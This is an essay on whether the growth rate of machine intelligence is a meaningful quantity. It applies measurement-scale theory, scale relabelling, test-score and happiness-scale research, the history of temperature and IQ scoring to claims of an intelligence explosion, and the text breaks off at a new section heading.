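# Whether the growth rate of machine intelligence is a well-defined quantity

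## What a growth rate of intelligence would measure

The singularity hypothesis holds that artificial intelligence (AI) able to improve itself will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate and soon far exceed human beings. Its defenders and critics tend to describe machine intelligence as demographers describe a population, saying that it doubles, grows exponentially or rises by orders of magnitude. A population has a growth rate because one can count people. Nobody can count intelligence in that way, and the numbers in use come from test scores, game results, computing budgets and statistical models fitted to them. The kind of scale these numbers form determines whether a growth rate calculated from them describes the machines or only how the numbers were assigned.

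In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

In Good's wording, one machine surpasses a human and another is better than its predecessor, but he does not say by how much. He had earlier used the word "explosive" in a more modest sense, to describe the pace of science. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) predicted an "explosive development in science" once machines could design their successors, and a note explained that this meant development far faster than any science had yet seen. Good also ordered minds from a small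 lizard through a human baby to the baby Newton, but his figures were for the cost of building them. The human baby would cost many times as much as the lizard, and Newton only a small percentage more than the human baby. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, similarly describes a sequence in which every generation of machines builds a more intelligent one.

Later formulations refer to amounts. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks the singularity hypothesis lacks support, but he states it with some care in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In his version, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. The hypothesis is that self-improvement will make this quantity grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human control humanity's future.

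These growth words presuppose a measured quantity. Calling growth "accelerating" compares gains in different periods, so gains at low and high levels must be measured in the same unit. An "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers whom Thorstad cites, set their minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, or 100 to 1,000 times a person's general intelligence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad also cites, the first doubling takes 7.5 months. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level by month 17.9 and goes to infinity at month 18.

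Thorstad describes a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in which continued growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. The forecast was wrong, which anyone could confirm by counting people. Checking Bostrom's figures would require some equivalent of a census for intelligence.

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept that applies to machines, but he makes an exception for very large numbers. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He writes that anyone who wants to assert this should explain which notion of intelligence makes it true, and why intelligence in that sense would bring the powers that the hypothesis ascribes to it. The request is fair,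 but it should apply to smaller factors too, since a factor of two raises the same difficulty less visibly. A concept can be coherent without giving multiples a meaning. For example, it is clear what it means for one mineral to be harder than another, but this doesn't settle what "twice as hard" would mean.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation could be measured. After seven years of debate, its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed counting any assignment of numerals by rule as measurement, and classifying scales by how their numerals can be changed without spoiling the scale. The more changes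 a scale allows, the less information its numbers carry. Numbers on football shirts can be swapped in any way because they serve only as names. Three other types of scale matter for growth.

On an *ordinal scale*, only the order of the numbers carries information. Race placings are an example, since the runner in second place may have finished a hundredth of a second or a minute behind the winner. The placings 1, 2, 3 could be replaced with 1, 10, 11 without losing information, because the order stays the same. Changing the numbers while preserving their order is called monotone rescaling.

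An *interval scale* allows one to compare differences, but its zero and unit are conventions. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where each is 18 degrees. The scale may be stretched and shifted by any change of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. Shifting the scale changes the ratios between values. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is numerically twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

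A *ratio scale* has a true zero, and the only permitted change is a new unit, x′ = ax. Length is the standard example. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres or inches.

A statement is *meaningful* on a scale if it is *invariant*, which means that it stays true, or stays false, under every change that the scale permits. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not meaningful in Celsius, because its truth depends on the choice of zero. Stevens offers a quick test. If one can add a constant to all the values and the scale still does its job, it is not a ratio scale, and if one can square or cube them, it is not even an interval scale. Suppose we square every score on a leaderboard of AI models with positive scores. The ranking stays the same, so a buyer can still use it to find the best model, but a forecaster who wants to extend the trend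 gets a different curve.

| Claim | Weakest scale on which it is meaningful | What one has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| B is more capable than A | Ordinal | Two levels, for order only |
| Progress is speeding up | Interval | Gains over equal stretches of time |
| The machine is as far above us as we are above mice | Interval | Two gaps between levels |
| Capability doubled | Ratio | One level as a multiple of another |
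| Capability grows exponentially | Ratio | Multiples over equal stretches of time |
| The machine is orders of magnitude smarter than us | Ratio | One level as a multiple of another |

The line about mice adapts a remark by Chalmers, which Thorstad quotes as another statement of how far the explosion is supposed to go. It requires less than "orders of magnitude" does, because one can compare two gaps without knowing where zero lies. If "as far" means "by as large a factor", the claim belongs in the ratio rows. Chalmers's main premise, which Thorstad calls the proportionality thesis, is that whenever intelligence increases, skill at designing intelligent systems increases in proportion. This requires more than the remark about mice does. Chalmers illustrates it with gains of 10 percent, and a percentage is a ratio. A rise from 20 to 22 degrees Celsius is 10 percent, but the same rise in Fahrenheit,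 from 68 to 71.6, is about 5 percent. Unless intelligence and design ability both have true zeros, the thesis can hold in one set of units and fail in another.

Stevens wrote that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales. He argued that they don't need to define zero intelligence, because the human attributes they measure usually exist in a large positive amount compared with the differences between people, much as everyday temperatures lie far above absolute zero. This approach works well enough for ranking schoolchildren but is of little help with machines, because claims about machine intelligence range from systems with hardly any ability to systems far beyond any person, and the multiples in those claims depend on where zero is.

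Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, report that Stevens's scheme caused considerable controversy among statisticians even as it dominated the methods of social statistics for almost fifty years. They object in particular to its use as a guide in designing statistical software. Stevens himself conceded that averages of ordinal data break the rules but lead to fruitful results in many cases, and that a ban on them would probably do no good. He added that the error is as large as the inequality between successive steps of the scale. That may be tolerable for an average over a narrow range, but a claim of acceleration compares the steps themselves, so unequal steps can create the whole effect. Even if one sets aside Stevens's rules about which statistics to compute, one can still ask whether a claim of growth holds after a harmless change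 of numbers.

### Speed, growth rate and acceleration

Confusion about the growth rate of intelligence comes from the quantity people divide by time, not from the unit of time. Calendar dates form an interval scale, but durations form a ratio scale, so "per year" has a clear meaning.

Let A be the level of some measure. The *speed of progress* is how much A rises per unit of time, dA/dt. The *growth rate* is the speed divided by the current level, (dA/dt)/A. *Acceleration* is a rising speed. Growth is *super-exponential* when the growth rate itself rises. Speed and acceleration need only an interval scale. The growth rate needs a true zero because it has A in the denominator, and so does any claim that growth is super-exponential.

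Speed and growth rate can move in opposite directions. If a measure starts at 10 and gains 10 points in the first year, 11 in the second, 12 in the third and 13 in the fourth, its speed rises every year while its annual growth rate falls from 100% to about 30%.

| Year | Level | Speed (points gained in the year) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 31 | 11 | 55% |
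| 3 | 43 | 12 | 39% |
| 4 | 56 | 13 | 30% |

This table shows progress accelerating if we compare yearly gains, but growth slowing by more than two thirds if we compare percentages. Both results are meaningful if the level is a length, but only the first is if the level is a temperature in Celsius, because moving the zero would change every percentage without changing which yearly gains are larger.

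Thorstad draws the same distinction, calling the two kinds of growth absolute and relative. A rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms, and a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in the absolute sense, since its speed keeps increasing while its growth rate stays constant. It also need not be dramatic. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. For this reason, Thorstad notes, most authors have something faster than exponential growth in mind when they write about an intelligence explosion. Their claim therefore depends even more on the scale, because a rising growth rate is a trend in ratios.

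An interval scale is enough for a weaker sense of "exponential". Gains on such a scale have a natural zero (no gain), so "the speed of progress doubles every year" is meaningful even though "capability doubles every year" is not. A forecaster who means only the first claim should say so, because it doesn't support any statement about how many times more intelligent a machine will be.

The mathematical literature on self-improvement uses the same definitions. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation dA/dt = kA, in which the speed is proportional to the level and the growth rate is the constant k. For growth to be super-exponential, he requires the growth rate to eventually exceed every constant. This is stricter than requiring it to rise, because a growth rate that rises from 10 percent towards a ceiling of 20 percent never reaches the 30 percent growth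 rate of an ordinary exponential.

It is harder to say what A measures. Ord introduces it as some measure of an AI system's cognitive capability, but observes that recent models often substitute something else. Tom Davidson and colleagues, for example, use A for computational efficiency, which determines how much research labour a given stock of computing hardware yields. Ratios of this efficiency are meaningful, so it can have a growth rate. But Ord points out that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that we still lack a model of an actual intelligence explosion. He thinks the substitution sidesteps "extremely thorny issues" about how to measure intelligence.

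### Order and distance

Those issues come down to two doubts, and arguments about AI progress often shift from one to the other. The first is whether AI systems can be ranked in a single order of intelligence at all. The second is whether, even if they can, the gaps between them have definite sizes.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes what ranking AI systems by an attribute would require. The representational theory of measurement starts with a relation between systems, such as "is at least as capable as", and looks for numbers whose order matches it. Such numbers exist only if the relation meets certain conditions. It must be transitive, for instance: if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. A single ranking also requires that any two systems be comparable, which can be difficult with AI. Suppose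 one program proves theorems well and plays chess badly, and another does the reverse. They can't be ranked by overall capability until somebody decides how much weight to give each skill, and different weights can reverse the ranking. Perrier warns that for attributes of AI the theoretical basis "for combining or even ordering" them can be tenuous.

Comparing machines with people adds another problem. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) raises the objection that difficulty may work so differently for humans and for machines that a common scale is wishful thinking. Good's definition largely avoids this problem, because a machine that surpasses every human in *all* intellectual activities ranks above them however the activities are weighted. If a system is ahead in some activities and behind in others, its rank can depend on the weights.

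Even a reliable ranking of systems by intelligence does not establish how far apart they are. The risk of assuming that it does is greatest when nobody observes the quantity directly. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes the choice of scale as arbitrary for a latent factor, which is a quantity inferred from patterns in test results. Some members of the British committee would have gone further and given up on measuring such quantities. One of them held that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to its stimulus has no meaning until somebody explains what it is to add sensations. Intelligence fails that standard because nobody knows how to add one intelligence to another.

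Stevens argued, with good reason, that the standard was too strict. He pointed out that with three suitably built balances, one could make a set of standard weights without placing two of them in the same pan. Addition is one way to construct a ratio scale, but such a scale strictly requires only some operation that determines when two ratios are equal. His example was the sone scale of loudness, for which listeners judged the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. Later theorists took the same side. The handbook chapter *Representational measurement theory* rejects the conclusion that no scientifically sound psychological measurement is possible, and presents the formal theory developed since 1950 as partly a reply to it.

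Measurement theory does not rule out a ratio scale of machine intelligence, but someone would have to supply a procedure for determining whether system B exceeds system A by the same factor as D exceeds C. People who disagree about AI would have to be able to repeat the procedure and get the same result. An interval scale would need a similar procedure for comparing differences.

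## How relabelling a scale changes the shape of growth

Without such a procedure, the numbers on a scale of machine intelligence only rank the systems. Growth across the same sequence of machines can look steady, slowing or explosive, depending on which numbers one chooses.

Let x(t) be the level of the best system at time t, and let y = f(x) be its new label. The function f must be increasing, so that a better system always gets a higher label, and we can take it to be smooth. By the chain rule, the speed of progress on the new scale is

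y′ = f′(x) · x′

and differentiating once more gives the acceleration:

y″ = f″(x) · (x′)² + f′(x) · x″

Since f′ is positive, the term with x″ keeps the sign of the old acceleration. The term with f″ adds acceleration if the relabelling f bends upwards and subtracts it if f bends downwards. An ordinal scale puts no limit on how sharply f may bend, so we cannot tell from the order of the systems alone whether progress is speeding up.

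Relabelling lets us choose the whole curve as well as the sign. Suppose x rises continuously over some period, and let g(t) be any other rising curve. We can relabel each level of x with the value of g at the moment x reached it. Higher levels came later and g rises with time, so the new labels keep the old order. The best system's label at time t is now g(t), so progress follows the curve we chose.

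Five imaginary AI systems, released a year apart, show how this works. Every column of the table ranks them in the same order.

| Year | x | 2^x | ln x | 1/(6 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Yearly gains | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.17, 0.50 |

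Progress is linear when measured by x, exponential by 2^x and slowing by ln x. The labels in the last column grow without limit as x approaches 6. A forecaster who had only that column would therefore predict a finite-time singularity in year six, while one who had only the x column would expect another step the same size as the earlier ones.

The exponential column also depends on where zero lies. If we add 100 to each value, or subtract 1, the yearly gains are still 2, 4, 8 and 16, but the percentages change.

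| Year | 2^x | Growth | 2^x + 100 | Growth | 2^x − 1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | 102 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 104 | 2.0% | 3 | 200% |
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 108 | 3.8% | 7 | 133% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 116 | 7.4% | 15 | 114% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 132 | 13.8% | 31 | 107% |

The speed of progress doubles every year in all three versions, but the growth rate is constant in one, rises sevenfold in another and falls in the third.

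Some claims of acceleration are harder to overturn than others. By the formula, progress accelerates on the new scale whenever f″/f′ is greater than −x″/(x′)². The left side measures how sharply the relabelling bends, and the right side depends only on the original history. If x doubles every year, the right side is −1/x. Taking a square root makes the left side −1/(2x), which is greater, so progress still accelerates on the new scale. The same is true of cube roots and all other fixed positive powers, but a logarithm turns the curve into a straight line. If x grows only as the square of time, a square root is enough to do this. A forecaster can therefore still claim that the doubling series accelerates if they can argue that no reasonable relabelling bends as sharply as a logarithm.

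Relabelling also changes the equations for self-improvement. In Ord's equation dA/dt = kA, if B is the logarithm of A, then B rises at the constant speed k. A researcher using A could report that smarter machines improve themselves faster, while another using B could report that the same machines improve at a constant pace. Ord calls this "measure-dependence" and considers it a big problem for attempts to track AI progress.

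### Claims that survive relabelling

Relabelling cannot change which of two systems ranks higher, or when a system at a given level first appeared. It also cannot change the time between two levels if they are identified by reference systems rather than numbers. In the example, getting from the second system to the fourth takes two years in every column. For the same reason, "developer Q is nine months behind developer P" stays true under any relabelling if it means that Q reaches each level nine months after P did. "Q's system is 20 percent worse" may not stay true, because the percentage depends on the numbers assigned to the levels.

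These durations aren't enough to show whether progress has sped up. Suppose it took two years to get from system A to system B and one year to get from B to C. Progress has sped up only if the step from B to C is more than half as large as the step from A to B, and we can't determine that from the order of the three systems.

One comparison of speeds does survive. Suppose two developers pass through the same level x, perhaps in different years, at speeds x₁′ and x₂′. On the new scale their speeds are f′(x)·x₁′ and f′(x)·x₂′. The factor f′(x) is the same for both because the level is the same, so it cancels:

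y₁′ / y₂′ = x₁′ / x₂′

If developer Q passes through level 2 twice as fast as developer P did, Q is twice as fast there on every smooth scale. In practice, an evaluator would time both developers between the same two closely spaced reference systems and compare the durations.

When two developers are at different levels, their speeds are multiplied by f′(x₁) and f′(x₂), which don't cancel in the ratio. If P is passing level 2 and a third developer, R, is passing level 5, and each gains one unit of x a year, they are equally fast in x. R is eight times as fast as P in 2^x and 16 times as fast in 1/(6 − x), but less than half as fast in ln x.

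This is a difficulty for the singularity hypothesis. A frontier developer that only moves forward passes each level once, so nobody can compare its current speed with its earlier speed at the same level. Showing that the frontier is accelerating therefore requires comparing speeds at different levels. One can still test whether a developer that uses AI systems for research crosses a given stretch of the scale faster than a rival that crossed it without them. A faster crossing would be evidence that AI speeds up research, although the second developer may also be faster because it can copy the first.

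### Test scores and happiness

Economists have had a similar dispute about children's test scores. Several studies had found a large gap between the scores of black and white children in the United States before they started school. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt instead found a modest gap in kindergarten that widened sharply in the early school years. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (2012, published 2013), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang asked how much of that widening depends on the numbers assigned to test results.

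They begin with a test of three skills that children learn in a fixed order, so that a child can be at one of four levels, a, b, c or d. Two black children are at a and c, and two white children are at b and c. A year later every child has moved up exactly one level. If the levels count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gap between the group averages has not changed. If b and c are almost the same level, the gap has fallen from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If a is close to b and c is close to d, it has grown from zero to 1.15. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.)

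Bond and Lang then examined two large American surveys. One follows the children of women in a long-running study of young people, and the other follows a national sample of children who entered kindergarten in 1998, of whom Bond and Lang used 11,414. For each survey, they searched by computer for the order-preserving relabellings that made the gap grow the least and the most between kindergarten and third grade.

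| Reading test | Labels | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of mothers' children | Original | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| | Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| | Most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Kindergarten class of 1998 | Original | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| | Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| | Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |

With one set of labels, black children in the survey of mothers' children start moderately behind and nearly catch up by third grade. With another set, the same answers from the same children show them starting almost level and falling far behind.

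The extreme scales the computer picked for that survey have long flat stretches and sudden jumps, and one might object that they are bizarre. Bond and Lang reply that such a scale may suit young children who differ mainly in whether they have acquired a few key skills, such as recognising words. They also tried a less extreme rule, choosing the labels on which early scores best predict later ones. Under this rule, the gap shrank slightly in the survey of mothers' children, from 0.24 to 0.19, but grew from 0.47 to 0.73 in the kindergarten class, with all of the growth after first grade.

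Another of Bond and Lang's calculations is closer to the problem with AI. They kept each child's rank the same from kindergarten to third grade and changed only the spacing of the scores. The gap still grew by 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations. Some specialists in educational measurement who heard about the paper responded "that is deeply disturbing" and others "that cannot be important", but none of those who wrote to Bond and Lang claimed that test scores form an interval scale. Bond and Lang also cite the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who wrote in 1966 that unequal units do little harm in rough studies of how two variables are related, but matter much more for something as fragile as a change in scores. Acceleration is even more fragile because it measures how a change itself changes.

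In *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), Bond and Lang extended the argument to surveys in which people call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers commonly assume that the happiness behind these answers follows a bell curve in each group, and then compare the averages. If a group's bell curve has mean μ and variance σ², relabelling each level of happiness h as e^(ch), where c is positive, stretches the top of the scale and changes the average to exp(cμ + c²σ²/2). The stretching therefore favours groups with larger variance. For example, if group A has mean 1 and variance 1, and group B has mean 0.8 and variance 1.4, A has the higher average when c is below 1, but B does when c is above 1. Unless the two variances are exactly equal, stretching either the top or the bottom of the scale in this way can always reverse the ranking.

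Bond and Lang's empirical appendix (2018) applies such relabellings to nine well-known findings. In European surveys, if happiness is assumed to follow a bell curve, a rise of one percentage point in unemployment lowers average life satisfaction as much as a rise of 1.73 points in inflation. Stretching the top of the scale slightly makes a one-point rise in either equally harmful. If happiness is as unequal as American incomes, unemployment no longer appears to reduce average satisfaction. Nigeria ranks first among countries when the labels stretch the top of the scale about as far as the American wealth distribution, and last when they stretch the bottom to the same degree.

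Other economists think that these reversals depend on implausible relabellings. Kaiser and Vendrik point out that a reversal requires an effect that differs across the range of happiness, such as one that makes miserable people more miserable and cheerful people more cheerful. Their paper *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* (2021) provides a test of whether any relabelling of the answers could reverse a given result. They find reversals impossible or implausible for many demographic variables in German data. They add that a reversal would require people to use the answer scale in a strongly non-linear way, whereas the evidence suggests that they use it roughly linearly.

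*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) replicated over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers. The direction and statistical significance of effects mostly did not depend on the labels, but their relative sizes did. The paper's experiments indicated that people's use of the scales is only mildly non-linear, but even modest non-linearity substantially changed the implied trade-offs.

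These replies justify much of happiness research, but they are less useful for measuring the growth of AI. A claim of acceleration compares the sizes of gains, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that this kind of result is sensitive to labels. The evidence of near-linearity also comes from people rating themselves on a short scale, so it is irrelevant to whether going from 40 to 50 percent on a programming test is as large a step as going from 80 to 90.

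### What could single out one scale

The derivation above shows that we need a reason to prefer one set of labels before we can define a growth rate. It does not prove that machine intelligence has no growth rate. Demographers could also relabel an exponentially growing population by its logarithm, which rises in a straight line, but they can still define the population's growth rate because there is a good reason to prefer the count of people. Other sciences have found several kinds of reason for preferring one set of labels.

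We use the ordinary scale for length because lengths can be physically added. Two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod, as anyone can check. If we labelled rods with the squares of their lengths, these three rods would be labelled 1, 1 and 4. To predict the result of joining two rods, we would take the square roots of their labels, add them and square the sum. The predictions would be just as accurate, but the arithmetic would be more complicated. Apart from the choice of unit, ordinary length is the only labelling on which joining rods means adding their numbers.

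Running two copies of an AI system does not add their intelligence in this way, because the number of copies measures how much work they can do in parallel, not how intelligent each one is. But measurement theorists can also detect additive structure indirectly, using conjoint measurement, which examines how two factors trade off in producing a result.

Temperature is a more encouraging precedent, since combining two buckets of water at 20 degrees does not make water at 40. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the history of measuring it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometer makers could mark the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the distance between them into 100 equal parts. But these parts represent equal steps in temperature only if the liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, and checking that requires already having a working thermometer. Thermometers filled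 with different liquids did give different readings.

| Thermometer | Freezing | | | | Boiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 26 | 57 | 100 |

If somebody heats a bath so that the mercury rises 25 degrees every hour, the water thermometer gains 5 degrees in the first hour, then 21, 31 and 43. The heating is steady on one instrument and accelerates on the other. (Water even fails to preserve order near freezing, because it contracts between 0 and 4 degrees.)

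In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault looked for a way to choose between types of thermometer without assuming in advance which was right. He required thermometers of the same type to give matching readings even when details of their construction varied. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. The test ruled out types that gave inconsistent readings, though it did not prove that air expands evenly.

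AI researchers could borrow the method by picking two reference systems, labelling them 0 and 100 on each of several tests, and checking whether a third system gets the same number on all of them. The tests would have to agree without further adjustment. If researchers could stretch or compress parts of each scale separately to get a match, they could make any two tests that rank the systems in the same order agree, so agreement would show only that the rankings match.

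Physicists later learned to define temperature without relying on a particular substance, but they still had to choose between scales. In 1848 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined a degree so that a given amount of heat descending by one degree through an ideal engine would do the same work at any temperature. In the 1850s he switched to a scale on which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other. In modern terms, the first scale is the logarithm of the second, so absolute zero is zero on the second scale and minus infinity on the first. The second scale prevailed because it closely matched the air thermometer and kept the gas laws simple.

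A third reason to prefer a scale is that it serves a purpose. In *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2018), Bond and Lang labelled each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. On this scale, after correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the gap developed over the first eight years of school. But they had already warned in an earlier paper that tying scores to an outcome still leaves a choice of scale. A scale tied to wages differs from one tied to the logarithm of wages, and choosing between them is essentially a judgement about welfare. One could likewise label AI systems by the value of the work they can do. The resulting growth rate would be meaningful, but it would be the growth rate of that value, and a scale chosen for another purpose could give a different rate.

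Philosophers of measurement disagree about what such choices accomplish. Realists hold that some attributes have magnitudes, with definite ratios between them, before anyone measures them, so a scale can be wrong. The psychologist Joel Michell takes this view and criticises his field for assuming, without testing, that mental abilities have this structure. Conventionalists hold that equal intervals mean nothing until people adopt a standard. The physicist Ernst Mach argued, for example, that there is no fact about which thermometer liquid expands most evenly until someone chooses one to define even expansion.

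The history of temperature partly supports the realist, since Regnault could not have made his air thermometers agree simply by deciding that they should, but the same physics allowed Thomson to choose between a scale and its logarithm, as a conventionalist would expect. Ord leaves open whether there is a fact about which measure of AI progress is more natural.

The disagreement between realists and conventionalists matters most when one measure of AI shows acceleration and another shows a straight line. A realist will conclude that at least one measure distorts the true spacing between levels of intelligence, and will look for evidence of which. A conventionalist will accept both as correct descriptions of the same machines and ask what each is useful for. On either view, anyone who claims that machine intelligence is accelerating has to name the scale and give a reason for preferring it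 to its logarithm.

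## IQ scores and the assumption of a single dimension

IQ is the obvious scale to try first, since psychologists have used it for more than a century and people who discuss superintelligence sometimes imagine a mind with an IQ of 300. It descends from a test that the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published in 1905. Their test gave each child a mental age, the age at which the average child does equally well. The early intelligence quotient, or *ratio IQ*, was mental age divided by actual age, multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as the average nine-year-old therefore had an IQ of 150.

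A ratio IQ divides one age by another, but it doesn't measure intelligence on a ratio scale, even though ages themselves form one. A mental age is a label for a level of performance, based on how long typical children take to reach it. They take twice as long to reach a mental age of twelve as a mental age of six, which doesn't make it twice as much intelligence. The scale also has an upper limit, because test performance stops rising in early adulthood. If it stopped at 18, an average 36-year-old would have a ratio IQ of 50.

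Psychologists now use the *deviation IQ* instead. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people of similar age, rank the results, and convert each rank into a point on a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. If a fraction p of the sample does worse than a given person, that person's score is

IQ = 100 + 15 · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the mean, that has a fraction p of the curve below it.

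| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 300 | 13.33 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

An IQ score is calculated only from a person's rank on the test. Suppose people at the 50th, 84th and 98th percentiles answer 30, 40 and 42 questions correctly on one test, and 30, 35 and 60 on another with more hard questions. Both tests would give them IQs of about 100, 115 and 130. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal because test makers chose a bell curve, and nobody has compared the two gains in ability. If test makers had chosen a curve with a long upper tail, like that of incomes, the second step would be larger than the first.

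Multiples of IQ have even less meaning. The mean of 100 is a convention, so an IQ of zero marks a very low rank, not an absence of intelligence. If test makers moved the mean to 500, scores of 100 and 200 would become 500 and 600, and the second would no longer be double the first. The spread is a convention too. Raymond Cattell's Culture Fair test uses a standard deviation of 24, so the rank scored as 200 on the usual scale is scored as 260 on his, while the average is still 100.

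The same conventions hide growth across a whole population. Performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade through the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Yet the average IQ stayed at 100 because test makers reset it with each new sample. The rise shows up only when examiners give people an older test and score them against its original sample. Even then, a gain of three points on a mean of 100 is not growth of 3 percent.

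Deviation IQ measures how rare a score is in the population. An IQ of 300 would mean that about one person in 10⁴⁰ does as well, which nobody could check with some eight billion people alive. The rarity of a score also doesn't show what the person can do. A machine that beats everyone on the test ranks first, whether it wins narrowly or by an enormous margin. In *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2023) points out that nobody can score an IQ of 500, however many questions they get right. Deviation IQ therefore stops working as a measure at about the level where the singularity hypothesis begins to matter.

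Some parts of IQ tests yield absolute amounts, such as reaction time in milliseconds or the number of digits a person can repeat backwards. These can be measured in a machine without comparing it to a population. But a cheap computer can reverse a list of a million digits, so a count that is informative about people may not be very informative about the intelligence of machines.

### Whether ability is a quantity

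Binet and Simon wrote that their intelligence scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence" but produces a hierarchy among diverse intelligences. Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for American use, underlined the words about a hierarchy in his copy and wrote "meaning?" next to them.

Joel Michell tells this story in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (2012) and suggests what Binet had in mind. A metre added to ten metres is the same as a metre added to a hundred. Some other attributes can be ordered, but the steps between their levels differ in kind. Michell's example is prison security. One prison might be more secure than a second because it has a higher wall, and a third more secure than either because it has better guards. An inspector could rank all three, but walls and guards have no common unit. If the step from an average child to a gifted one involves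 different mental capacities from the step from gifted to genius, then intelligence is like prison security, and no improvement in testing will make it a quantity.

Michell thinks psychologists have never seriously investigated what kind of attribute intelligence is. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of constructing procedures to estimate its amounts. In his view, psychometricians, the specialists in mental testing, skipped the scientific task. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) calls their field pathological because it accepts its central hypothesis without testing it and then overlooks the omission. Michell attributes this partly to Stevens's broad definition of measurement and partly to the prestige and research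 money that quantitative science attracts. He would drop the charge if psychometricians simply admitted that they are assuming, for now, that mental attributes are quantities.

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied to an earlier version of this argument. They concede that psychologists often add up correct answers and call the sum a measurement without justifying it. They defend item response theory, a family of models in which a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. These models predict patterns of answers, and psychometricians regularly reject them when the predictions fail. Testing such a model means testing several assumptions at once: that ability is a quantity, that only one ability matters, and that the chance of success follows a particular curve.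 Borsboom and Mellenbergh see nothing pathological in this, because scientists in every field test hypotheses together.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh also deny that ability must pass the test Michell recommends, conjoint measurement, which checks whether ability and difficulty make additive contributions. They imagine a badly written question that leads some clever people to think of a more complicated answer than the one the tester wants. Such a question could break the additive pattern even if ability were a genuine quantity.

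In his rejoinder, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell answered that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models. In his 2008 paper, he adds that test makers typically discard the questions that fit a model badly. A good fit may therefore show only that they chose their questions well.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh give a reasonable defence of psychometrics as a science, but their concession matters more for growth rates. They concede that researchers can use test answers to check the spacing of abilities only in combination with an assumed curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer. If so, a researcher can stretch the spacing, adjust the curve to compensate, and predict exactly the same answers.

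### One ranking for different kinds of mind

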